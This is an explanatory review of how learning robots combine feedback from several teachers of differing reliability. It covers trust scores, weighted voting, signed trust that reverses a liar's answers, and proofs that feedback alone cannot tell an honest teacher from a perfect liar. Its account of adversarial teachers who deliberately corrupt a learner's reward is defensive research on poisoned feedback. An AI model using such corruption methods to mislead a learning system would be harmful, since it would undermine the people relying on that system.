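1. Use each person's answers to estimate their error rates, treating the current best guesses as the truth.
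2. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each possible answer is.

The model can store a separate error rate for each true answer, which suits the generous teacher described earlier. Yamagata and colleagues use the same alternating procedure, with the task reward as extra evidence in the second step.

*REALM* (2026), a similar method, learns how far to rely on each annotator while it trains a language model. It ranked simulated annotators correctly in every test. On datasets with more than two possible answers, it estimated a good annotator's expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99, against a true value of 0.9. On a dataset with only two possible answers, that estimate fell to 0.28. This is a concern for robot learning, because right/wrong labels and choices between two behaviours also have only two possible answers.

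In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) tried a version of Dawid and Skene's model on a simulated walking robot. Two of its five programmed teachers were reliable, two answered at random and one favoured the worse behaviour. The robot's total reward levelled off at about 850 and later dropped to about 700. It reached about 950 with the researchers' own method, which gives each teacher a trust value that can be negative.

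### Counting evidence for and against each teacher

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, designed a trust score for robots that learn from several teachers' right/wrong labels without a task reward to check them against. For each teacher, the robot keeps running totals of positive evidence, p, and negative evidence, n. It converts them into a trust score with formulas from subjective logic, a form of probability theory that records how much evidence stands behind an estimate:

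- belief = p / (p + n + 2)
- disbelief = n / (p + n + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (p + n + 2)
- trust = belief + 0.5 × uncertainty

A new teacher has an uncertainty of 1 and a trust of 0.5. If p is 8 and n is 2, belief is 0.67, uncertainty is 0.17 and trust is 0.75. If p is 80 and n is 20, trust rises slightly to 0.79 and uncertainty falls to 0.02.

The robot then has to combine the teachers' labels. Suppose it asks whether an action is the best one. A teacher with a trust of 0.9 says yes, and two with a trust of 0.6 say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule compares how probable these three answers are in each case:

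- If yes is right: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- If no is right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability of yes is therefore 0.144/0.180, or 0.8. Weighted voting instead adds up the trust on each side, which gives yes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 0.43. The two methods reach opposite verdicts from the same answers. (The paper's printed formula for the negative vote repeats the positive one; the sum should run over the teachers who said no.)

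Bayes' rule makes better use of accurate trust scores but is a poor way to begin. When every teacher has a trust of 0.5, it gives yes a probability of 0.5 whatever they say. A few lucky answers can also give a bad teacher too much influence. Weighted voting is steadier, because it starts out as an ordinary majority vote. Guo and colleagues therefore blend the two:

P(yes) = (1 − u) × Bayes + u × weighted vote

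Here u is the average uncertainty of the teachers who answered. If the trusted teacher has p = 17 and n = 1, and the other two each have p = 11 and n = 7, all three teachers have an uncertainty of 0.1. The blended probability of yes is 0.76, so the robot treats the action as right.

The robot then uses this verdict to update its trust in the teachers. The size of the update is the gap between the probabilities of yes and no, so close votes change trust very little. Here the gap is 0.76 − 0.24, or about 0.53 using the unrounded probabilities. The robot adds 0.53 to the positive evidence of the teacher who said yes and to the negative evidence of the two who said no, whose trust scores fall from 0.60 to 0.58.

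The robot also stores the teachers' answers for every action in every state. When the same situation comes up again, it recalculates the verdict with its latest trust scores and asks the teachers again with a probability of 1 minus the gap, which is 0.47 in this example. It pools any new answers with the old ones, so it can correct an early mistake without asking about everything twice.

### What the simulations found

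Guo and colleagues first tested the voting rule on its own, with 50 simulated teachers and 1,000 yes/no questions. Each teacher had a 10% chance of answering any question, so the robot usually got about five answers per question. The researchers varied the teachers' average accuracy from 51% to 100%, as well as how much accuracy differed between teachers, and ran each setting 100 times.

The blend was almost always the most accurate method. Ordinary and weighted voting were slightly better only when all the teachers were equally accurate and right less than 75% of the time, since there were no differences between teachers to learn. The advantage of tracking trust grew as the teachers became more varied. Even so, only 487 of the 900 comparisons between the blend and other methods were statistically significant.

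In the second simulation, a robot learned to cross a 10 × 10 grid without falling off a cliff. Its only reward came from five programmed teachers, all of whom answered every question. The researchers compared three ways of using their feedback:

| When the robot asks | Amount of feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Once for each action in each state | Lowest | Wrong labels often trapped the robot in loops, and training took almost twice as many steps as with MTIRL when average accuracy was below 80% |
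| Again when the verdict is doubtful (MTIRL) | Slightly higher | Closest to the best policy when average accuracy was between 55% and 90% |
| After every action | About ten times as much as either of the others | Fewest training steps, but no better policy than asking once |

Asking after every action did not help much because a new wrong answer could replace an earlier right one. When the teachers were right 70% of the time on average, MTIRL brought the robot about 90% of the way to the best policy, compared with around 70% for a single teacher. The benefit of asking again was less certain because only 38 of 100 comparisons with the other two approaches were significant.

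In both simulations, more than half of the teachers were better than chance. The teachers also made their errors independently of one another, which is the most favourable case for any method based on agreement.

### Weighting a crowd

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses agreement among teachers to combine their choices between two behaviours. Every teacher sees the same pairs of clips. The robot builds a table of how strongly each teacher's choices vary with every other teacher's. It then calculates the table's leading eigenvector, a list of numbers that captures the table's main pattern, and uses these numbers as the teachers' weights. For each pair, the robot records a choice of clip A as +1 and a choice of clip B as −1, multiplies each by its teacher's weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, A wins.

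If errors are independent, each teacher's weight should in theory be proportional to how far their accuracy is above 50%. Ruth, at 90%, would get four times as much weight as Daniel or the visitor, at 60%, and could outvote both of them combined. Like the agreement formula, the method doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it does require at least 51% of the crowd to share the same goal.

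The researchers simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 teachers, most of whom made errors in 15% to 40% of their choices. They based this range on an earlier study of people that found error rates of 12% to 37%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of 300 crowds, and it was usually more accurate than the best individual teacher. Most of the gains over a majority vote were below four percentage points, but they were larger when teachers' error rates differed more.

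Small gains in accuracy can add up, because the robot asks about behaviour it learned from earlier answers. In one crowd of 15, the weighted vote was about four points more accurate than a majority vote. Robots trained on the weighted vote did better than those trained on the majority vote at all three simulated movement tasks, and on two of them they came close to robots trained on perfect labels. In a second crowd, where the two kinds of vote were about equally accurate, the robots performed similarly. The robots' scores are averages that leave out the best two and worst two of every ten runs.

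The weights can also reveal a group with a different goal. In a simulation with a hopping robot, 11 teachers wanted it to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, a weight of around zero separated the two groups. Later, the robot could do both at once, so the groups preferred the same clips and their weights no longer differed. In a larger crowd, with groups of 110 and 40 teachers, the researchers used the early weights to sort teachers into two groups and then held a separate vote in each. The results matched the groups' real preferences almost perfectly.

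Earlier research on the same weighting method used "cartel" to mean a group trying to corrupt the result. Chhan and colleagues use it for any minority that consistently disagrees. The method calculates weights the same way in both cases, so a low weight doesn't show whether four people are sabotaging the robot or simply want it to jump. How a robot should treat a truthful minority is a separate question.

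### Who knows what, and whom to ask

A single score per teacher still doesn't show the difference in reliability between Ruth's advice on cups and her advice on tools. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) told their learning system in advance how expert each simulated teacher was on different parts of the task, and left estimating that expertise for later.

Czempin, Freedman and colleagues addressed that problem in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (2025). As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, their method trains a neural network to represent the reward while learning each person's expertise. Expertise takes the place of β in the logistic choice model and can vary with the situation, so Ruth could have a high β for cups and a β near zero for tools. The main experiments assume that nobody is adversarial, and β cannot be negative. The method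 learns from a fixed set of choices and uses a small, trusted set of answers to decide which version of the trained model to keep.

A robot that has estimated each person's reliability can choose whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), a system picks the teacher whose next answer would reduce its expected error the most. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a system that also decides when to stop asking and act. Every question takes up at least some time that the system could have spent on its task. This setup assumes that all teachers share one goal and that the worst of them answer at random.

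A less reliable teacher can be more informative than a more reliable one. A teacher with a β of 50 will practically always choose the better of two options, whether it is better by 2 points or by 6, so the robot learns only which one is better. A teacher with a β of 0.5 chooses the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 2 points and 95% of the time when it is 6. If the robot asks this teacher repeatedly, it can estimate the size of the gap from how often she makes mistakes. The robot needs this information when it has to weigh a small chance of something excellent against a larger chance of something good.

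Freedman and colleagues simulated a system that recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are relevant. The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 1,000 steps, the version that chose both when and whom to ask earned the highest average reward and learned the most accurate relevance scores. A version that chose when to ask but got a random professor usually failed to identify the best conference.

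The comparison with a fixed schedule of questions is less convincing, because those systems had to learn from the professor with a β of 0.01. This professor picks the more relevant kind of paper 50.7% of the time when the gap is 3 points and 50.2% of the time when it is 1 point. Telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of answers, so a mistaken answer is informative only if the teacher is moderately reliable.

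The researchers also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were three COVID-19 tests, including a cheap but unreliable symptom survey and an expensive but accurate laboratory test. The method found the most effective vaccine with few tests. A strategy that never tested anyone earned slightly more reward because it avoided the cost of testing, but it did not identify the best vaccine.

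The system needs to know each teacher's β, and Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it by repeating one question. If Ruth picks the better of two options 88% of the time and Daniel picks it 73% of the time, her β is twice his. The robot must already know which option is better to make this calculation. Freedman and colleagues also warn that such estimates may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, in which case the system would rarely ask some groups of people.

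### When teachers share a mistake

A shared error looks like agreement. Suppose the visitor stops looking at the cups and copies Daniel. Both are still right 60% of the time, and each still agrees with Ruth 58% of the time. The only change is that they now agree with each other on every cup, so their agreement score rises from 0.04 to 1. The formula that correctly put Ruth's accuracy at 0.9 now gives:

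accuracy = ½ + ½ × √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.58

It also rates Daniel and the visitor as perfect. Ruth's answers have not changed, but her rating has gone from the best of the teachers to the worst.

Teachers can make the same mistake without copying each other. They may have read the same wrong instructions or be looking from the same bad angle. In Scherf and colleagues' sorting study, for example, counting how many teachers agreed would have strengthened the false belief about colour. If five independent teachers with a C of 0.8 agree, the odds that they are right are 1,024 to 1, but the odds are only 4 to 1 if all five are repeating what one of them said.

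In MTIRL, the error also grows over time, because the robot updates its trust using its own verdicts. Suppose Daniel thinks the dishwasher has run and tells the visitor so. Ruth knows that it hasn't. As the robot puts each dirty cup on the shelf, Daniel and the visitor say "right" and Ruth says "wrong". All three start with a trust of 0.5, and each cup presents a new situation. The formulas then give:

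| After cup | Size of the trust update | Trust in Daniel and in the visitor | Trust in Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The first verdict is a simple majority vote, and it raises the robot's confidence in the next one. By the tenth cup, that confidence is high enough that the robot would ask about the same situation again less than 3% of the time. With Ruth's trust at 0.10, the Bayesian part of the vote treats her "wrong" as strong evidence that the action is right. If Daniel then discovers his mistake and everyone starts to agree, her trust will take about nine more cups to rise back above 0.5.

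Daniel and the visitor may both be right about most things, so the assumption that most teachers do better than chance could hold for the household as a whole but fail for this dishwasher.

A stable group of wrong teachers has a similar effect on other methods that learn trust and the goal together. In one of Hosseini and colleagues' simulations, with one reliable teacher and three who favoured the worse option, their method learned the wrong goal in all 200 runs. Chhan and colleagues' weighted vote would have the same problem if most of the crowd shared an error. Their simulated teachers tended to make mistakes on the same close comparisons, but this is less harmful because people who guess on a hard question will not all give the same wrong answer.

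Yamagata and colleagues avoid the problem by having their robot judge each teacher against the task reward, not against other teachers. The robot then multiplies the policies from each teacher's labels. If a teacher with a C of 0.9 calls an action right and one with a C of 0.2 calls it wrong, the odds that it is right are 9 × 4, or 36 to 1. Their eight simulated teachers had an average C of only about 0.55, yet the robot learned almost as fast as one that knew the true C values from the start. If the reward is correct, teachers who share a mistake don't gain trust from their numbers. However, the teachers still influence what the robot tries before it has earned enough reward to judge them.

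## Reversing the feedback of a teacher who is reliably wrong

If a robot knows that a teacher always picks the worse of two options, it can learn as much from that teacher as from one who always picks the better one. Suppose the robot shows someone two ways of carrying a cup, one level and one tilted, and the person has mixed up the two answer buttons. Every answer is wrong, so the robot can get the right answer by reversing it. Reversal doesn't help if the teacher answers at random, because random answers contain no information about which option is better.

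In information theory, one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A teacher who is always right supplies one bit per answer, and so does a teacher who is always wrong. An answer supplies 0.53 bits if the teacher is right 90% or 10% of the time, 0.19 bits at 75% or 25%, and none at 50%. This symmetry explains why a teacher with a C of 0.2 was about as useful to Yamagata and colleagues' robot as one with a C of 0.8.

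A reliably wrong teacher is as informative as a reliably right one only when there are two options. If Ruth's kitchen had five shelves and the visitor always named a wrong one at random, each answer would rule out one shelf and leave four, whereas an honest answer would identify the right shelf. Reversing feedback therefore works well for choices between two behaviours but badly for action advice.

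### Trust below zero

Some of the methods described earlier already reverse feedback. Advise does so when C is below one half, REPaIR reverses labels that contradict the task reward, and RIME, by Cheng and colleagues, reverses single choices that look very unlikely. TriTrust-PBRL, the method that Hosseini and colleagues published in 2026, instead learns whether to reverse everything a particular teacher says. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from choices between behaviours.) It gives each teacher a signed trust, α, and models their choices as:

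P(teacher prefers A to B) = σ(α × ΔR) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × ΔR))

ΔR is the reward of A minus the reward of B. This is the logistic choice model again, with α in place of β and no rule against negative values. If the level carry is worth 2 points more than the tilted one, the formula gives:

| α | Probability that the teacher picks the level carry | What the robot does with the answers |
|---|---|---|
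| 1 | 0.88 | Follows them |
| 0 | 0.50 | Ignores them |
| −1 | 0.12 | Reverses them |

The person with the mixed-up buttons and a visitor who lies on purpose would both get a negative α, so a negative value does not imply bad intent.

TriTrust-PBRL extends *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a system designed to learn from relatively few human choices. A PEBBLE robot first explores without any feedback, looking for unfamiliar states, so that its early clips are worth comparing. A neural network then learns a reward function from a teacher's choices between them. Whenever that function changes, the robot recalculates the rewards of all its past experience, so it can keep learning from old attempts.

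PEBBLE treats all answers alike, whoever gave them. If one of four teachers always lies and each answers a quarter of the questions, one in four of the answers PEBBLE receives is wrong. TriTrust-PBRL also records who gave each answer, which can reveal that all the wrong ones came from the same teacher.

### How the trust values move apart

The robot learns α by predicting each answer and then correcting its error. In the simplest version, the rule is:

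change in α = step size × (answer − predicted probability of A) × ΔR

The answer is 1 if the teacher picks A and 0 if they pick B. Suppose A is the level carry, the robot already estimates ΔR as 2, and everyone starts with an α of 0.01. The robot then gives each teacher a 0.505 probability of picking A. With a step size of 0.1, Ruth's choice of A raises her α by 0.099, and the visitor's choice of B lowers his by 0.101. A third person who guesses will pick A half the time, so their α changes by an average of −0.001 per answer.

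A proof by Hosseini and colleagues explains that small negative average. For a random teacher, the expected change in α is zero when α is zero and otherwise moves α back towards zero. A random teacher who gains some trust through luck will therefore tend to lose it again.

The robot updates its reward estimate by a similar rule, but multiplies the prediction error by α instead of ΔR. Once the visitor's α is negative, his vote for the tilted carry raises the estimated reward of the level carry.

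In this simple version, learning stalls if α grows very large, because the predictions become almost certain. Learning also barely begins if every α is close to zero, as it is at the start. The researchers therefore use tanh to squeeze each α into the range from −1 to 1, then divide all the squeezed values by the largest magnitude among them. If Ruth, Daniel, the visitor and the guesser have squeezed values of 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.05, their normalised values are 1, 1, −1 and 0.125. Squeezing and normalising change the size of a step in α but never its direction.

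When the robot updates the reward, it also weights each teacher by their share of the total trust, ignoring minus signs. The guesser's weight and normalised α are each an eighth of Ruth's, so while ΔR is still small, one of his answers moves the reward about 1/64 as much as one of hers. The visitor's answers move the reward as much as Ruth's do, but in the opposite direction to his choices.

Finally, the researchers split the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, into two parts. One part adjusts the reward with the trust values fixed, and the other adjusts the trust values with the reward fixed. Only the first part uses the weights. Without this split, the robot could reduce its error by giving less weight to a teacher it predicted badly, even if that teacher's answers would be useful if reversed.

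In the earlier comparison with Dawid and Skene's model, where only two of the five teachers were reliable, the simulated walker reached a total reward of about 950. With squeezing and normalisation but no weights, it levelled off at about 550 because the reward model was learning from the random answers.

### Two explanations that fit the same answers

The learning rule seems to identify the liar, but the example assumed that the robot already knew which carry was better. If it has to learn the reward and the trust values together, two opposite explanations fit the answers equally well:

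| | Level is better | Tilted is better |
|---|---|---|
| ΔR (level minus tilted) | 2 | −2 |
| α for Ruth and Daniel | 1 | −1 |
| α for the visitor | −1 | 1 |
| Probability that Ruth picks level | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability that the visitor picks level | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Only the product of α and ΔR affects the predictions, and reversing both signs leaves that product unchanged. More answers would not help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict every answer equally well.

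The size of the reward is ambiguous for the same reason, since doubling every reward and halving every α changes nothing. Adding a constant to every reward also changes nothing, because the robot uses only differences. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no other ambiguities remain if two conditions hold:

1. The comparisons link all the clips, so that a chain of compared pairs leads from any clip to any other. Comparisons by teachers with an α of zero do not count.
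2. Shared questions link all the teachers whose α is not zero. Two teachers are linked directly if both judged the same pair of clips and the clips differ in reward. Others can be linked through a chain of teachers.

Without the second condition, each teacher has a separate sign problem. Suppose Ruth judges only clips of cups and the visitor judges only clips of plates. If the visitor picks clips of plates stacked on their edges, the robot can't tell from Ruth's answers about cups whether he is being honest about an unusual wish or lying about an ordinary one. If both of them also judge one pair of cup clips, and Ruth picks the first clip 88% of the time while the visitor picks it 12% of the time, their α values must be equal and opposite. The robot can then interpret his answers about plates relative to hers.

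Dividing by the largest α fixes the scale, because the largest magnitude is then always 1, but it doesn't fix the sign. Even under these conditions, the robot is left with two candidates, the intended goal and its exact opposite. The theorem also assumes that the robot knows the probability of every answer exactly, which would take an unlimited number of answers.

### Why the majority decides

Since the answers do not distinguish between the two candidates, the outcome depends on where learning starts. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero for everything and an α of 0.01 for every teacher. Normalisation raises each α to 1, so the robot fully trusts every teacher at first. The trust values cannot change yet, because the rule multiplies each change by ΔR, which is zero.

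The reward therefore changes first, as it would in an ordinary vote. When Ruth and Daniel pick the level carry and the visitor picks the tilted one, the two honest answers outweigh the false one and ΔR becomes positive. From then on, Ruth's and Daniel's answers agree with the reward, so trust in them stays positive. Trust in the visitor falls below zero, and the changes in reward and trust reinforce each other.

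If Daniel is away and the visitor brings a friend who joins in the joke, the robot learns the opposite goal by the same process. The first votes make ΔR negative, the two jokers keep their positive trust, and Ruth's becomes negative. This is worse for her than being outvoted in a system without negative trust, because the robot now reverses her honest answers. The more often she asks for level cups, the more evidence it counts for tilting them.

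The researchers tested this in small synthetic tasks where they knew the true reward. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the true one was above 0.5. All runs were correct with three reliable teachers and one adversarial teacher, but none were with one reliable teacher and three adversarial ones.

They also tried every mixture of reliable, random and adversarial teachers in a group of ten. Across the synthetic experiments, the method found the intended reward in about 99% of runs that met the reliable-majority condition, meaning that reliable teachers outnumbered adversarial ones. Random teachers do not count towards either side, so two reliable teachers can be enough in a group of five, as they were for the simulated walker.

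This result depends on starting at zero or fairly close to it. Neural networks usually start with random values, which amount to an arbitrary opinion about the goal, and a strong enough opinion can outweigh the teachers' first answers. In a separate set of 200 runs per setting, the researchers varied the typical size of the reward gaps before training:

| Typical starting gap | Correct with three reliable, one adversarial | Correct with one reliable, three adversarial |
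|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 5% |
| 1.4 | 34.5% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 16% | 81.5% |

With large starting gaps, the minority usually won. A robot that started this way would usually fail with an honest majority, so large gaps would be a useful defence only if the robot knew in advance that the majority was dishonest.

### Teachers who lie only some of the time

Reversing a teacher's feedback helps only when the teacher is wrong more than half the time. Hosseini and colleagues kept three reliable teachers and varied how a fourth misled the robot. When the fourth teacher reversed every answer, the estimated α for that teacher became clearly negative. The estimate also settled below zero for teachers who favoured the worse option only weakly, with true α values of −0.5 and −0.25. When two options differ in reward by 2 points, these teachers pick the worse one 73% and 62% of the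 time, respectively.

When the fourth teacher flipped each answer with a probability of 50%, α settled at about zero. When the probability was 25%, α dipped below zero early in training and then settled at a mildly positive value. In both cases, the robot down-weighted the teacher's feedback but did not reverse it.

This is the right response if the robot can use only one number per teacher. Suppose the visitor would normally pick the better carry 88% of the time but flips a quarter of his answers. He then picks it 69% of the time, which corresponds to an α of 0.4. Reversing his answers would make a moderately useful teacher harmful. But with an α of 0.4, each of his lies still pushes the reward in the wrong direction.

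Like C, a single α averages over all of a teacher's feedback, and the researchers leave for future work the case where trust varies with the situation. α also takes time to adjust when a teacher changes. If the person with the mixed-up buttons notices the mistake and starts answering correctly, the robot will keep reversing their answers until enough correct ones have raised α above zero.

### Tests on simulated robots

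For the full robot tasks, the researchers adapted programmed teachers from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Each teacher calculates its answers from a true reward function that the robot cannot see. Researchers can then measure how well the robot has learned the goal, which is difficult with a real person because nobody can observe that person's reward function.

B-Pref's six standard teachers are:

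- one who always picks the clip with more reward
- one who follows the logistic choice model with β = 1
- one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time
- one who skips a question if both clips are poor
- one who calls close comparisons a tie
- one who gives more weight to the end of each clip.

PEBBLE often did poorly with the second and third of the six teachers, the only ones Lee and colleagues designed to give wrong answers at random. None of the six systematically prefers the worse clip, so a method could do well on this benchmark without any protection against a teacher who does.

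Hosseini and colleagues added that missing teacher. In their main tests, three reliable programs and one adversarial program taught each simulated robot. They compared TriTrust-PBRL with PEBBLE, RIME and MCP. MCP, short for "mixing corrupted preferences", is a 2025 method by Heo and colleagues that blends comparisons with one another to dilute the effect of any wrong answer. Hosseini and colleagues also trained a robot directly on the true reward to show what was possible. They averaged ten runs for each method.

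In Sweep-Into, a robot arm has to push an object into a target area. TriTrust-PBRL succeeded in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for the robot trained on the true reward. RIME levelled off at roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal learns to run, TriTrust-PBRL earned a total reward of about 800, while RIME, the best of the other three, earned at most 570. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high success rate when an arm had to open a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

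The gaps between methods were smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random. In Sweep-Into, every method learned something with this teacher, and TriTrust-PBRL started more slowly than RIME but later overtook it. Most of TriTrust-PBRL's advantage therefore comes from handling a teacher who is consistently wrong.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. RIME and MCP look for wrong answers one at a time without using the teachers' identities, and Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that neither was designed to handle a systematic liar. The adversarial program also behaved exactly as a negative α describes. The results show that knowing who gave each answer helps a great deal against this kind of liar, but a person who misled the robot less regularly would be harder to handle.

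A further experiment tested whether an adversarial teacher is more useful than a random one. Five programs taught the simulated walker, with between 500 and 5,000 comparisons in total. After 500 comparisons, the walker's total reward was 263 with two reliable and three random teachers, and 533 when an adversarial teacher replaced one of the random ones. The same replacement helped in three of the four pairs of groups that the researchers could compare, and the average gain across all four was 98 points. That average fell to 36 points at 1,000 comparisons and had disappeared by 3,000, when the reliable teachers alone had supplied enough information. With only five runs per setting, the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction fits the theory. When most of the informative teachers were adversarial, more comparisons did not bring the same improvement.

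The theorem does not cover any of these robot tests, because it requires teachers to share some questions and here no two teachers judged the same pair of clips. The researchers chose this arrangement because crowdsourced teachers often work on separate questions. Only the shared reward network connected the teachers. If the network learns from Ruth's answers that level cups are better, it can predict what an honest person would say about a different pair of clips, and the visitor's answers to that pair will look reversed. This worked in the simulations, but Hosseini and colleagues say that how much carries over from one teacher's clips to another's depends on the network and the data. For example, Ruth's answers about cups may be of little use for checking a visitor who judges only plates.

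Every teacher was also a computer program, so nobody has yet shown that the method can recognise a person who is reliably wrong. The programs all based their feedback on the same true reward, except those that answered at random or reversed it. People may want different things, and the researchers warn that reversing the feedback of a teacher who wants something different could override a legitimate minority view.

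## What feedback alone cannot reveal

A robot has to identify who is lying before it can reverse their feedback, and Hosseini and colleagues' method cannot do this from the answers alone. Any robot that checks feedback only against other feedback has the same problem.

Suppose a robot has to learn whether cups go upright or upside down in the cupboard, and its only teacher corrects it 20 times, always towards upside down. The teacher may be honest and want the cups upside down. Or the teacher may be a perfect liar, who wants them upright and always asks for the opposite. The argument that the robot cannot find out has three premises:

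1. The robot's only evidence about the goal is the feedback it is trying to judge.
2. An honest teacher who wants the cups upside down and a perfect liar who wants them upright give exactly the same feedback.
3. Before the first correction, the robot has no reason to think one of these teachers more likely than the other.

The first two premises already imply that no weighting of the feedback can distinguish the teachers. A trust score is calculated from the feedback, so the same feedback produces the same score, and the robot stores the cups the same way for both teachers. If the third premise also holds, the robot can do no better than guess.

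More corrections don't help. A robot that gives each explanation a 50% chance at the start will still do so after 2,000 corrections. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that applies to any archive of past observations. Suppose a method chooses upside down 70% of the time after seeing this feedback. It is then right 70% of the time with the honest teacher and 30% of the time with the liar. These two figures can never add up to more than 100%, so every method fails at least half the time with at least one of the teachers. Learning people's preferences is still possible, but more feedback cannot replace a missing kind of evidence.

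Real liars usually slip up. A visitor who gives false corrections as a joke might hesitate, or forget the joke and put a cup away upright. But a robot that relies on such slips has no protection against a careful liar, or against an honest person who has mixed up the two answer buttons without noticing.

### When rewards may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a more general version of this argument. In their model, a corruption function turns the true reward in each state into the reward the robot observes. The corruption might come from a broken sensor, a software bug or a supervisor's mistake. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy.

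If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the robot observes the same rewards. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Suppose it puts away 100 cups and earns a true reward of 1 for each cup stored the correct way, which is upright in one world and upside down in the other. If it stores 30 upright and 70 upside down, it earns 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. The best policy earns 100 in either, so the robot's regret is 70 or 30. Storing half the cups each way gives the lowest possible worst-case regret, 50, while the worst policy could lose 100. On average, tossing a coin for each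 cup works as well as any learning method.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since nothing connects the observed reward to the true one if the corruption can take any form. Their next result is less obvious because it holds even when only a few rewards are false. Suppose the robot can choose between ten arrangements of the cupboard, worth between 0.1 and 1, and knows that at most two of the rewards it observes are false. It tries all ten and settles on the one its evidence favours. In the worst case, that arrangement is truly worth 0.1, and the one that looked worst is worth 1. The robot then gets 0.9 less than it could have at every step, even if it treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. An ordinary fault would rarely affect exactly those two arrangements, but a liar could target them.

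One partial defence is to choose at random among all the options that look good enough, rather than take the one that looks best. The researchers tested this in a small simulated grid with four good squares, each worth 0.9, and one worthless square that appeared to be worth 1. A standard learning program averaged a true reward of about 0.01 per step because it stayed on the false square. Programs that chose at random among the good-looking squares averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, though results varied widely between runs. This defence works when false rewards are rare, but it doesn't help against a teacher who reverses all feedback.

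### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

A robot might instead prefer the simplest explanation of the feedback, and an honest teacher seems simpler than a liar. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that preferring simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They model a person's behaviour using a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including all of their biases and mistakes. They assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person would teach it nothing more.

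Any reward function fits a person's behaviour if the robot pairs it with a suitable planner. If a planner p and a reward function R explain the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p does the opposite of what p would do with the same reward function. For example, if someone asks for the cups to be placed upside down, the robot could conclude that she wants them that way and asks for what she wants, or that she wants them upright and asks for the opposite.

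The researchers measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a short instruction, "reverse both signs", turns a program for one of these explanations into a program for the other, so the two have similar lengths. This assumes a reasonable programming language in which such instructions are short, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". In the usual formula, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so even a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1. But which one is shorter could depend on the choice of programming language, and that choice is not evidence about the person.

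Preferring simple explanations also favours some empty ones, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, wants exactly what they do at every moment, or wants the opposite and fails every time. A program for any of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few short instructions. Every other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanations people would consider sensible are longer.

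In one of their examples, Alice decides to stay in a poker hand against Bob. She may want his money and think that she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think from his confidence that he has the better cards. Her decision fits both explanations. Her choices in other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, might help an observer tell which is right, but only if the observer assumes that she usually acts to get what she wants.

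A robot needs a similar assumption to learn from what people do when they aren't teaching. If the visitor asks for upside-down cups but turns his own cup upright, most people would conclude that he prefers it upright. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

A robot's assumptions about the person determine how much it can learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning a task. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can identify the best action in each state but generally not how the learner ranks the others. If it assumes that the learner follows the logistic choice model, it can also estimate the reward function with bounded error.

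### Five ways to break the tie

Each of the following replies rejects one premise of the argument about the cups, and each has a cost.

| What the robot relies on | Premise it rejects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that most people are honest | The robot has no reason to favour either teacher | It is wrong about every perfect liar, however long they teach |
| A verified task reward | The feedback is the only evidence | Someone must be able to specify the goal correctly |
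| A trusted teacher | The feedback is the only evidence | The robot must know who this person is and that they are honest |
| Physical evidence | The feedback is the only evidence | It settles facts but not preferences |
| Feedback about other states | Honest and false feedback are identical | It fails if the feedback is false everywhere |

The belief that most people are honest is the easiest of these to adopt, and most robots already rely on it. If 95% of teachers are honest and both ways of storing cups are equally common, a robot will be right 95% of the time by believing its teacher.

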